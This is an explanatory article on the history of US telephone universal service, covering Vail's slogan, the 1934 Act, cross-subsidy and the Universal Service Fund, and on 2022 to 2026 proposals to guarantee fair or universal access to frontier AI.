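# Telephone universal service as a model for access to frontier AI

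## From Vail's slogan to the Communications Act, 1907 to 1934

Universal service is the policy goal that a basic service should reach everyone at affordable and comparable terms. In the United States the phrase is most closely associated with the telephone. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) adopted it as a slogan in 1907, Congress set out the duties of telephone companies in the Communications Act of 1934, and a 1996 law backed those duties with a subsidy fund. Since about 2022, scholars, politicians and AI executives have been asking whether the law should guarantee access to frontier AI as it came to guarantee telephone service. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outside businesses send requests to such a model, and pay for its answers, through an application programming interface (API). Providers bill this use by the token, a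 snippet of text often shorter than a word.

The telephone guarantee consisted of three obligations. Under the *duty to serve*, a provider may not refuse a reasonable request for service. *Nondiscrimination* means that customers in similar situations get similar prices and quality. The third, which may be called *affordable reach*, requires someone to extend service, with a subsidy if need be, to people who are poor or costly to serve. A company can meet the first two obligations by connecting every house along its line at one published price, yet leave a farm eight miles past the last pole without a telephone. Serving that farm at a price the farmer can pay usually requires someone else to cover the difference.

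The duties to serve and not to discriminate are much older than the telephone. Under English common law, an innkeeper with an empty bed could not turn away a traveler who offered to pay. A common carrier, a business that carried goods or people for the public, also had to serve all who reasonably asked, on just terms. American legislatures and courts soon applied the rule to telephones. An Indiana statute of 1885, set out in a court opinion by Chief Justice Niblack, required telephone companies to supply all local applicants "without discrimination or partiality". In *State v. Kinloch Tel*, a Missouri court treated it as settled that a telephone company was a common carrier in the sense that it had to serve anyone who met its reasonable requirements.

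In the *Express Cases* of 1886, however, the US Supreme Court held that carriers had to serve the public without discrimination but did not have to carry for other carriers. Milton Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, explains that courts applied the same reasoning to telephones, so a telephone company had to serve customers but did not have to connect with its competitors.

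### Rival networks

Few households had a telephone in the early 1890s. Alexander Graham Bell's patents had given the Bell companies, the group that AT&T later headed, a monopoly, and after 18 years of it the country had about 252,000 telephones, or 0.36 for every hundred people. By Mueller's figures for 1895, businesses made up 90 percent of users. The 72 largest cities had 21 percent of the population and 57 percent of the telephones, while rural areas had 62 percent of the population and 3 percent of the telephones. Mueller attributes this pattern to Bell's copying the telegraph, which served businesses in the main commercial centers and never entered the home. Cost does not explain the pattern well, because big urban exchanges with hand-operated switchboards were expensive to run and small exchanges were cheap.

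Bell's basic telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies quickly began to compete. They started in the market towns that Bell had passed over, connected neighboring exchanges with short toll lines, and then expanded into the cities. By 1907 they had about half the market. MacDougall (2006), in *Long Lines*, gives the census count as roughly 3,106,000 independent telephones and 3,013,000 Bell telephones, giving the independents just over half. Mueller puts their share at 49 percent.

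Bell refused from the beginning to connect with the independents, and by 1898 the organized independents had stopped asking, since their exclusive hold on the small towns was their best advantage over Bell. A merchant on the Bell exchange could not call a customer on the independent exchange in the same town. By 1907 about 57 percent of cities had two separate exchanges. In a typical city where the rivals were evenly matched, some 12 percent of users paid for both, most of them businesses that could not risk missing a call, and the rest could reach only people on their own exchange.

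Mueller's central argument is that this rivalry, which he calls "access competition", built the network. A telephone is worth more the more people it can reach. When rival companies refuse to connect, the one that signs up a new subscriber keeps the whole benefit, whereas if they must connect, its competitor gains too. So each side had reason to reach unserved places first, cut the price of joining, and link its exchanges quickly. Average local rates fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. Bell companies sometimes charged a dollar a month, or nothing, in cities where they were losing subscribers. Bell also offered farmers who had built their own lines a connection for $2 a year when the independents wanted $10. A Bell representative admitted in 1909 that his side had built "exchanges and toll lines that we ought not to have constructed" except to outdo the adversary.

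By 1920 the country had 13.4 million telephones, or 12.7 for every hundred people. Thirty percent of households had one, as did 38.7 percent of farms and 86 percent of Iowa farms.

The timing and the geography both support Mueller's thesis. Under the patents, the number of telephones had been growing by about 5 percent a year, and farm telephones later became most common in the Midwestern states where the independents were strongest. His figures are weaker evidence for the more contentious half of the thesis, that telephones spread because companies *refused to connect*. The end of the patents also let new manufacturers sell equipment, and Iowa's farmers may have been better able to pay than farmers elsewhere. Competition between connected companies might have spread telephones too, perhaps more slowly. And after a quarter century of competition, seven households in ten still had no telephone.

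### What Vail meant

Theodore Vail, who had resigned from Bell's management 20 years earlier, returned as president of AT&T in 1907 in the middle of this fight. His annual report for that year used the phrase "universal service" for the first time, and the 1909 report added "One System" and "One Policy". Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that Vail was proposing to end the split between networks. Many later writers have taken the slogan as a promise of a telephone for everyone, with some customers subsidizing others, but Mueller argues that this reads a policy of the 1970s back into 1907.

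Vail's own reports support much of this. He wrote in 1908 that a telephone with nothing at the other end of the line is "not even a toy". Its value grows with the number of connections, so two separate systems each sell a partial service. He then argued that only companies under common control could make all the connections work together. He rejected forcing rivals to connect, because a small competitor would then share the benefit of Bell's larger list of subscribers without having built it. He concluded that there should be a single integrated system under Bell's direction. Mueller adds that if Vail's main aim had been more telephones, his case against competition would have made no sense, since everyone could see that competition was producing them.

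Vail's private instructions also fit this reading. In February 1908 he urged Bell's regional companies to leave territory that was "more or less unremunerative" to sublicensees, independent firms that could use Bell's lines if they agreed not to connect with Bell's direct competitors. In 1907 such firms already ran 777 exchanges in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, while Bell ran 310. Sublicensees brought much of small-town America into the "universal" system, using capital from outside Bell.

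The historian Richard John, in *History of Universal Service and the Postal Monopoly*, written for a federal review of the postal system in 2008, reads the slogan more broadly. He finds three goals in it: connecting every telephone in the Bell network, joining the telephone to Western Union's telegraph, and extending lines to neglected parts of town and country. Vail did speak of bringing the telephone to "every man's door". John argues that the vagueness was deliberate, because a loose phrase let AT&T advertise its public spirit, weaken support for its rivals and head off hostile regulation without committing to anything outsiders could measure. Before Vail adopted the phrase, American newspapers of the 1870s had used "universal service" for the European military draft, and Wanamaker's department store had used it around 1900 to sell silk.

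John also traces the modern obligation's civic ideal to the post office, whose founders wanted information to circulate because they thought a republic needed educated citizens. Nobody called that mandate universal service at the time, but Vail knew the institution as an employee. He had risen to general superintendent of the railway mail before Bell hired him in 1878, according to American Heritage's *The Business of America*.

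The two historians disagree less than they first appear to. Mueller grants that Vail made gestures toward service for all, including a 1910 statement that "some sort of a connection" should be within everyone's reach, and John does not claim that Vail ever said who would pay for it. The slogan is therefore a weak precedent for affordable service for all. It gives much better support to the claim that a network loses value when its users cannot reach one another.

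### Monopoly in return for regulation

Vail was willing to accept public control in exchange for a single system. His motive was partly defensive. In 1906, according to *The Competitive Years*, a history of 1894 to 1914, he passed on advice that regulation was coming anyway and that the company might get easier terms by "coming forward now and agreeing to it." In 1907 he said he was content with public control so long as it was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just" and left capital a fair return. A few years later a newspaper item, *Control and Publicity for Public Service Corporations*, reported his view of regulation as "It ought to have come and it ought to stay." He feared public ownership as the alternative. In his report for 1913, he told shareholders that all monopolies should be regulated and that "Government ownership would be an unregulated monopoly."

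Economists had given Vail an argument for a single telephone system. Richard Ely of the University of Wisconsin wrote in 1900 that two telephone companies could not do the work of one, because the purpose of a telephone is to bring people together and rival systems separate them. His argument differs somewhat from the usual case for a natural monopoly, which is that one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several. Large manual exchanges cost more per subscriber as they grew, and Mueller concludes that the telephone monopoly arose because customers wanted one network on which they could reach everybody, and that cheaper supply played no part. If he is right, requiring competitors to connect their networks might have met the same demand. Many utility regulators of the time were asking for this requirement, and Vail fought it.

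The federal regulation AT&T got in return was light. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which mainly regulated railroads. Over the next 24 years the commission considered four telephone rate cases. The states regulated more actively, and between 1910 and 1920, 31 of them set up commissions to oversee telephone companies.

Antitrust law slowed AT&T's consolidation of the industry for a while. The company had bought control of Western Union and was buying up independents, and the Justice Department threatened to sue. In December 1913 AT&T settled in a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment, agreeing to sell Western Union, stop acquiring competing telephone companies and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Mueller dismisses the offer of connection because it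 excluded exchanges within 50 miles of each other and he found no evidence that a single independent ever used it. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, argue that the settlement held back consolidation more effectively than most historians have thought. Mueller also accepts that it blocked Bell from buying its competitors, so both accounts can be right.

Janson and Yoo put more of the blame for the return of monopoly on the federal government, which took over the telephone system as a war measure for a year from July 31, 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson used his control to push rival companies to combine. Janson and Yoo also trace the ideal of universal service to that year, and to a deliberate government attempt to run telephones like the mail rather than to AT&T's advertising. Mueller, by contrast, dates the social meaning of the phrase to the 1960s and after. The year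 provides little evidence of affordable service in practice, because the Post Office raised rates sharply and added a charge for new connections, and lost public support for keeping the system as a result.

In 1921, Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws so that local exchanges could combine with regulators' approval. Graham, who wrote the act, repeated Vail's 1907 argument to Congress, saying that nothing annoyed an ordinary person more than having to keep two telephones and being unable to reach everyone on either.

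### The Communications Act

Thirteen years later, Congress passed the law that people most often cite as the charter of universal service. The *Communications Act of 1934*, approved on June 19, created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it the job of overseeing telephones, which the railroad commission had neglected. Section 1 states that the commission's purpose is to make communication service available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", with adequate facilities and at reasonable charges. This explains why Congress created the commission but places no duty on any company. Section 2 applies the Act to interstate and foreign communication, which left ordinary local service largely to the states.

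The Act's common carrier provisions impose duties similar to those the law already placed on innkeepers. Section 201 (*47 USC 201*) obliges every interstate carrier to furnish service "upon reasonable request therefor" and requires its charges and practices to be "just and reasonable". It also lets the FCC, after a hearing, order carriers to connect their lines with one another, so Bell and the independents could no longer rely on a gap in the law to keep their networks apart for interstate service. This power comes closer than anything else in the Act to what Vail had meant by "universal", though he had wanted a connected network without competing companies.

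Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination in charges or service, and undue preference for a particular person, class of persons or locality. The discrimination ban covers "like" communication service, so a carrier may charge different prices for services that really differ. The penalty was originally a modest $500 for an offense and $25 for each day it continued, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Section 203 made the ban enforceable in practice by requiring carriers to file their schedules of charges, known as tariffs, with the FCC and display them publicly. A carrier could not lawfully depart from its tariff, and a customer who suspected that a competitor was getting a better deal could look up the price.

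As Mueller points out, the 1934 Act never uses the phrase "universal service" and sets up no subsidy for telephone users. He reads the "all the people" language of section 1 as boilerplate, and the legislative record supports this reading. Sam Rayburn, who sponsored the bill in the House, said that it left existing law unchanged apart from the transfer of authority to the new commission and some minor amendments. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Act of 1934* likewise describes the Act as mostly a consolidation of earlier legislation. "Boilerplate" may be too dismissive, since later policymakers relied heavily on the wording. Still, Congress made the duty to serve and nondiscrimination binding on carriers in 1934, while affordable reach was only a goal in the preamble until section 254 gave it a legal footing in 1996.

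## How telephone service was paid for and extended, 1934 to 2026

The 1934 Act did not make anyone responsible for paying for remote farmers' telephone service. Regulators let AT&T charge some customers well above cost so that others could pay less than cost, a practice known as cross-subsidy. The Fifth Circuit's *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on today's subsidy fund, quotes an earlier description of the arrangement as "a combination of implicit and explicit subsidies". Most of the money was implicit, meaning that it was built into the price of a call or a line and did not appear in any budget.

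### Cross-subsidy and its collapse

The largest transfer went from long-distance callers to local callers. The wire between a house and its exchange costs about the same whether the household makes fifty long-distance calls a month or none, so there is no one correct way to divide its cost between the two services. Regulators still had to divide it, because states set local rates and the FCC set interstate rates. State commissions wanted cheap local service, and AT&T's cost of carrying long-distance calls was falling as microwave radio and coaxial cable replaced older lines. Callers got only part of the savings, because regulators used the rest to shift a growing share of the local wire's cost into long-distance rates. By the early 1980s, interstate calls accounted for roughly 8 percent of the time local lines were in use but paid for about a quarter of those lines' fixed costs.

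Businesses also paid more than households for much the same line, on the theory that a telephone was worth more to them. Rural households often paid no more than city ones, although their lines might be several times as long. The share of homes without a telephone fell from about one in five in 1960 to 7 percent in 1980, according to the census. Incomes rose over the same period, so cross-subsidy can't account for all of the decline.

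The system worked only while the customers who overpaid couldn't switch to another company. Suppose a call costs 10 cents to carry and sells for 30, with the other 20 cents supporting local lines. A new company that doesn't have to support local lines can charge 20 cents and still make a good profit. When a caller switches to it, the old company loses the subsidy along with the customer. In 1969 the FCC let a small firm, MCI, sell private lines to businesses between Chicago and St. Louis, and by the end of the 1970s court decisions had opened ordinary long-distance calling to MCI as well.

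AT&T settled a federal antitrust suit in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. The breakup ended the transfers of money between AT&T's long-distance and local divisions, which competition from MCI had already begun to undermine. Long-distance companies instead began paying local companies "access charges" for each minute of calling. Large businesses could avoid these charges by running their own lines straight to a long-distance carrier, so the FCC shifted part of the cost to a flat monthly charge on every line. In 1985 it set up Lifeline, a discount for poor households, to help offset the new charge.

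Hausman, Tardiff and Belinfante (1993), in *The Effects of the Breakup of AT&T on Telephone Penetration in the United States*, found that the share of homes with a telephone rose despite the higher monthly charge, which many people had expected to drive households off the network. They attributed the rise to cheaper long-distance calls, which attracted more households than the higher price of local service drove away, since people buy a line partly to call out of town. If they are right, the biggest cross-subsidy of the monopoly era was meant to help more households get a telephone but by the end was reducing the number that had one.

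### Section 254

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition too. Under section 253 of the U.S. Code's communications title, states may not prohibit any company from offering telephone service, but they may impose universal service requirements on a "competitively neutral" basis. This ended cross-subsidy inside a protected monopoly, so Congress wrote section 254 to replace it with open payments into and out of a common fund.

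The section begins with principles. Services should be of good quality and affordable. Rural and low-income customers should get service and rates reasonably comparable to those in cities. All carriers should contribute fairly, and support should be "specific, predictable and sufficient". Schools, libraries and health care providers should have access to advanced services. The FCC may add principles in the public interest.

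Congress did not list the services that everyone should have. Section 254(c), in the text that OpenJurist reproduces, defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC sets periodically. In choosing services the agency, advised by a joint board of federal and state regulators, must consider how far each one

- is essential to education, public health or public safety;
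- has, through customers' own market choices, "been subscribed to by a substantial majority of residential customers";
- is already being deployed by carriers in public networks;
- is consistent with the public interest.

The agency has to consider all four tests, but Congress did not make any of them a strict requirement. If the agency takes the take-up test seriously, most households must first buy a service with their own money before the subsidy extends it to the rest. This protects contributors from paying for a technology that few people turn out to want, but it delays help for anyone who needs the service early.

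Section 254(d) requires every carrier of interstate telecommunications to contribute, and it lets the FCC require the same of other telecommunications providers. The FCC has used this power to require contributions from companies that carry calls over the internet. To receive high-cost or Lifeline money, a company must generally be an "eligible telecommunications carrier", a status that state commissions usually grant. An eligible carrier must offer the supported services throughout its area and advertise them.

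The 1996 Act left some implicit subsidies in place, so the Fifth Circuit slightly overstates the change when it writes that the Act eliminated them "altogether". Section 254(g) still forbids a long-distance company to charge rural customers more than urban ones, even if serving them costs more. City callers therefore still cover part of rural callers' costs through the prices they pay.

### The four programs

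The FCC created the Universal Service Fund under this section and uses it to run four programs. Support totaled $8.45 billion in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026).

| Program | What it pays for | 2025 support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Carriers' networks in rural, island and other expensive areas | $4.55 billion | 54% |
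| Schools and libraries (E-Rate) | Discounts on communications services, larger in poor and rural areas | $2.38 billion | 28% |
| Lifeline | A discount for low-income households, usually $9.25 a month | $924 million | 11% |
| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural clinics and hospitals at roughly urban prices | $601 million | 7% |

Only a ninth of universal service funding goes to people because they are poor. More than half goes to companies based on where their customers live, so well-off households on subsidized rural lines also benefit.

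### The contribution factor

Each quarter the FCC sets the percentage of interstate and international revenue that carriers must pay into the fund. In outline:

contribution factor = projected program cost ÷ assessable revenue

In the official calculation, the FCC first subtracts the program cost from revenue. Carriers may pass their contributions on to customers, and the money they collect this way counts as revenue, so without the subtraction they would be charged a fee on the fee. The FCC then reduces the result by 1 percent to allow for contributions it will never collect. With C for cost and R for revenue, the factor is C ÷ [0.99 × (R − C)], rounded up to the next tenth of a percent.

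The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives a projected cost of $2.003 billion, which is 27.7 percent of the projected revenue of $7.222 billion. The contribution factor is higher, at 38.8 percent, because the FCC divides the cost by a smaller base of $5.167 billion, which it gets by subtracting the cost from revenue and then taking off 1 percent of the remainder. The factor would have passed 42 percent if the agency had not used $125 million in unspent funds to reduce the schools program's needs.

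Falling revenue, not rising costs, caused this increase in the contribution factor. In the first quarter of 2026, the programs needed $2.061 billion from revenue of $7.604 billion, and the factor was 37.6 percent, according to the FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025). By the third quarter, the programs needed less money, but the factor was higher because revenue had fallen by 5 percent. USAC, the fund's administrator, put fourth-quarter revenue at $6.910 billion in its *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), and the factor rose to 42.0 percent. Even if costs had stayed at their third-quarter level, the drop in revenue would have raised the factor above 41 percent.

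The factor also rises at an increasing rate as revenue falls. Because the FCC subtracts program costs from assessable revenue before dividing, a 10 percent fall in revenue from the third-quarter level would raise the factor by about 16 percent, to 45 percent. The next notice exceeded even that, setting the factor for the first quarter of 2027 at 48.3 percent, the third record in a row (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). At that level, the programs cost nearly a third of all the revenue the FCC can assess.

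According to a Broadband Breakfast article reposted on longform.social, the contribution factor was below 6 percent in 2000 and stayed under 20 percent until the end of 2018, while spending held fairly steady and interstate voice revenue shrank. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) reports that the assessable base had fallen by more than 47 percent since late 2015 and that the fund now supports broadband much more than voice. The FCC is therefore paying for broadband with money collected from the voice service that people are leaving for it.

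A factor of 48.3 percent applies only to the interstate and international part of a telephone bill, so a carrier may add up to $4.83 for every $10 of those charges. The charge takes no account of income, and customers can avoid it by switching from calls to messaging apps, which shrinks the base again. The old long-distance subsidy had the same weakness, because the customers who paid for it could also leave.

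### Britain's designated providers

For broadband, Britain instead imposed a universal service obligation, in force since March 2020, on firms designated by the communications regulator Ofcom. These are BT in most of the country and KCOM in the Hull area. A home or business that cannot get a download speed of 10 megabits per second and an upload speed of 1 megabit per second may request a connection. Under Ofcom's original rules, the provider had to build the connection if the work cost no more than £3,400. If it cost more, the customer could pay the excess. Some remote households received quotes of tens of thousands of pounds.

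American carriers seek eligible status because it brings in money. In Britain, a designated firm must provide the service and is compensated only if Ofcom finds that the cost is an unfair burden and has the industry share it. The government therefore does not need a standing fund or a quarterly rate. But this works only where a firm is large and stable enough to carry the cost. Unless Ofcom orders compensation, either the firm's shareholders pay or its other customers again cross-subsidize the service.

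### What the subsidies achieved

Counting subsidized households overstates the effect of a subsidy, because many of them would have bought telephone service anyway. In *Estimating the Impact of Low-Income Universal Service Programs*, Ackerberg, DeRemer, Riordan and colleagues (2014) used census records of individual low-income households and price differences between places to estimate who would have subscribed without help. They found that the subsidies raised subscription, and that Link-Up, a companion program that cut the one-time charge for starting service, did more per dollar than Lifeline's monthly discount. This is probably because a connection charge deters people who have no telephone, while a monthly discount goes mostly to people who would have kept theirs. The study covers landlines, so it is weak evidence about mobile or broadband discounts today.

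Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, studied E-Rate using data on every public school in California from 1996 to 2000. The program covered between 20 and 90 percent of a school's costs, depending mainly on how poor its students were, so they could compare how schools responded to different prices. By the last year, California had about two-thirds more classrooms with internet access than it would have had without the subsidy. Test scores did not measurably improve, but two years of subsidy is a short time to change how schools teach, so this doesn't rule out later benefits. The evidence that a subsidy spreads a technology is much better than the evidence that the technology then helps the people who receive it, though advocates often treat the two as one claim.

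Running the fund costs relatively little. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Fund Size Projections for Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an administrative budget of $68 million for the quarter, a little over 3 percent of the programs' funding needs. The same filing estimates that 9.1 percent of Lifeline payments in fiscal 2025 were improper, up from 6.0 percent a year earlier. It puts the fiscal 2025 rate for the High Cost program at 3.3 percent. Checking the incomes of millions of households is harder than checking a few thousand carriers, though the dollar amounts of improper payments were similar, at $76 million for Lifeline and $62 million for High Cost.

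### The fund in court

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the fund by six votes to three. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, had argued that Congress had given the FCC unlimited power to raise money and that the FCC had passed that power to a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC). USAC is a nonprofit that the FCC set up in 1997 to bill carriers, pay out support and prepare the projections used to set the contribution factor. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Kagan's opinion held that section 254 gives the FCC "determinate standards" for running the program, according to HWG's *Supreme Court rules that Universal Service Fund satisfies non delegation test* (2025).

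Consumers' Research won on a narrower point in October 2026. The Government Corporation Control Act requires specific authorization from Congress before an agency creates a corporation to act for it, and the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had never specifically authorized USAC. Because the FCC had relied on USAC's projections, the court struck down the 38.1 percent factor for the last quarter of 2025 and sent the case back to the agency. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, note that the reasoning would also apply to later quarters, and Consumers' Research has already challenged every factor set since the 2025 decision. Carriers must keep paying in the meantime, and consumer groups plan to contest the ruling. Congress could fix the problem by authorizing USAC in a statute.

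On April 15, 2026, the FCC asked for public comment on reforming the operations and management of USAC, which administers the Universal Service Fund. The request was part of what the FCC (2026) calls a "top-to-bottom review" of the fund's programs.

### Telecommunications and information services

The 1996 Act also set which companies owe a carrier's duties. *Telecommunications* means sending a user's chosen information between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An *information service* offers the ability to generate, store, transform, process or retrieve information through telecommunications. A company is a common carrier under the Act only if it sells telecommunications to the public.

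An ordinary telephone call is clearly telecommunications. Broadband is harder to classify, and the FCC has changed its classification several times. In 2024 the agency classified broadband as telecommunications so it could impose net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic or favor some of it for payment. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in *In re MCP No. 185*. The court held that broadband providers sell an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. It interpreted the statute for itself, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

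Broadband is therefore subsidized, but the common carrier rules of 1934 do not apply to it. Carriers that take high-cost subsidies must offer broadband in return.

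## Proposals to guarantee access to AI, 2022 to 2026

Most proposals to treat AI as a utility include one or two of the three telephone duties. Some would make AI companies deal fairly with businesses that build on their models, which corresponds to the duties to serve and not to discriminate. Others would guarantee every person a minimum of AI, which corresponds to affordable reach.

### Fair terms for AI customers

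The earliest work, by legal scholars, concerned fair terms of access. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposed remedies. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate the lower layers and also sell products in the higher ones, so a developer may depend on a supplier that competes with it.

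One remedy is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, and a similar rule could stop cloud companies from selling models or applications. Narechania and Sitaraman like this tool because it is easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company owns the prohibited business. A nondiscrimination rule is harder to enforce because the regulator has to monitor prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

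Narechania and Sitaraman would nevertheless apply nondiscrimination and equal access rules at several layers, including models and APIs. Providers would be "open to all comers", with limited exceptions, and charge similar users similar prices. Both duties come from older telephone regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that without equal pricing, a company could avoid its duty to serve a customer by quoting a price the customer could not pay. They also suggest a common API that would let developers switch easily from an OpenAI model to a Google one, much as telephone customers can now keep their numbers when they change companies.

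They propose less to make access widely affordable. Their closest proposal is a public option, a government service that competes with private ones at a set price. A public cloud, for example, could keep computing affordable for researchers. They do not propose a subsidy for households.

In July 2025 the socialist magazine Jacobin published Matt Huber and Holly Buck's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*. The article compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications, to electric infrastructure. It would force large AI systems to provide "reasonable rates and access", and it also calls for a public jobs program for displaced workers. Reasonable access resembles the duty to serve. Reasonable rates go further than nondiscrimination because a regulator would have to judge the price itself, but a reasonable rate can still be more than a poor household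 can pay.

### Windsurf and the neutrality rule

The most detailed fair-terms proposal was *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), published in January 2026 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. It proposes a neutrality rule that would ban model providers from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers. Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose software wrote and reviewed code at a user's request and ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and in early May the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, had agreed to buy it for $3 billion.

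Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off Windsurf's API access to Claude models. Some frustrated users left for competing products. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Ramzanali and Rajan point to a further incentive for Anthropic, which sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

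OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another startup bought the rest of the company. Windsurf now offers Claude again, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and others.

Anthropic's two reasons should be treated differently. Computing capacity can run short, and a provider that rations it evenly does not discriminate. Kaplan's reason is closer to Bell's refusal to connect with the independents, because Windsurf was a customer about to become part of a competitor. A rule protecting Windsurf would therefore go beyond the common law of the *Express Cases* and would be more like the FCC's power to order carriers to connect.

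The report's draft statute follows section 202 of the Communications Act. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model on offer. The ban would cover favoritism toward companies in which the provider has invested. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has backed Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not unreasonably favor Harvey over its competitors. Providers also could not

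- bundle a model with products that it does not need;
- give affiliated companies first call on scarce computing power;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it.

Each provider would have to post its prices and its policies on quality of service and on denying service. This is weaker than the tariff requirement of 1934, because providers would not have to file their prices with an agency and the draft does not require them to keep to what they post. Providers could sell different tiers of service at different prices, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably.

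The draft would let a provider comply with other laws and refuse to serve an entity that a foreign adversary controls or that appears on federal sanctions, export-control or national security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also mean to let providers block fraud and security threats, but read literally, their clause says only that the statute does not *require* a provider to protect against them. The draft has no size threshold, so it would cover a small startup's model as well as OpenAI's.

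Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The outcome would have depended on how a court read "similarly situated", since Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was unlike its other customers.

The draft creates at most a conditional duty to serve, whereas section 201 imposes a duty to serve on request. A provider that sells to one developer would have to sell to similar developers, but a provider that closed its API to everyone would probably not break the rule. A provider that kept its newest model for its own staff might not break it either. The report would count a provider's own uses in the comparison, but the draft text refers to "customers", which may not include an in-house team. The draft also does not require reasonable prices or provide a subsidy. It would protect a startup from a supplier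 that is also a competitor, but it would help people who cannot afford AI only indirectly, if fairer terms led to cheaper applications.

### Public ownership and the layers of the industry

In June 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed ending private control of frontier AI companies, which a neutrality rule would leave in place. His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*, would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, as in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, and pay every American an annual dividend. Publicly appointed or elected directors would hold a majority on the board of each frontier AI company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up their controlling interests in companies that develop frontier AI.

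The plan cites state utility commissions as a precedent, but only for public control over major decisions. It includes none of the three telephone duties. A public board might offer cheap service to everyone, but the plan doesn't require this. A government that owned half the shares and paid dividends from them would also gain from high prices. People could spend the dividend on AI or anything else.

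In October, Sitaraman (2026), who directs the Vanderbilt group, took a more selective approach in *AI as a Public Utility*. He explains that American law never had a single model for utilities. Lawmakers identified them by traits they tended to share, such as supplying services that many other activities depended on and operating in markets where competition worked badly. Each industry got its own mix of rules. Universal access was one goal, along with reliable service and preventing monopoly abuses. For AI, he asks which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools suit each one.

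The proposals differ so much partly because they apply to different layers of AI services. A neutrality rule would apply to the model layer, where developers buy access. A guaranteed minimum would mainly apply to finished applications such as chatbots, which most households use. A public option could belong at a lower layer, cloud computing. A March 2026 paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that if the AI boom ends in a crash, Congress could turn stranded data centers into a public cloud.

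### A guaranteed minimum

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "universal basic compute", an early version of a guaranteed minimum. Every citizen would get a share of the computing power behind a future model he called GPT-7. The plan would provide affordable reach but impose neither of the other two duties, since it would not affect how OpenAI treats the businesses that buy its models.

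OpenAI later began to speak of access to AI as a right. In August 2025 its head of policy wrote, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, that the Industrial Revolution had led to rights such as public education and that access to AI should be at the center of a new set of rights. In March 2026 Altman said he could "see a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", and Sitaraman takes this remark as his starting point. Electricity and water companies usually have to serve everyone in their territory at prices a regulator approves, but Altman's remark did not commit OpenAI to either requirement.

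OpenAI's fullest statement on access to AI is a 13-page paper of April 6, 2026, reported in Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*. Its "right to AI" would give schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities affordable access to foundational models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. But Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes a passage that limits the promise. OpenAI writes that some systems may need controls for safety, and that participation in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". Instead, it writes, people should have AI that is useful and affordable. The passage does not name anyone who must supply this AI or pay for it.

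So OpenAI's right to AI does not guarantee frontier AI. This is defensible because a basic service can be valuable without being the best available, but people who cite the paper in support of universal access to frontier models want more than it proposes. Critics also doubt OpenAI's commitment to this position. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* notes that the company lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have created a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The article also allows for a kinder explanation, that OpenAI objected to a state regulating the matter.

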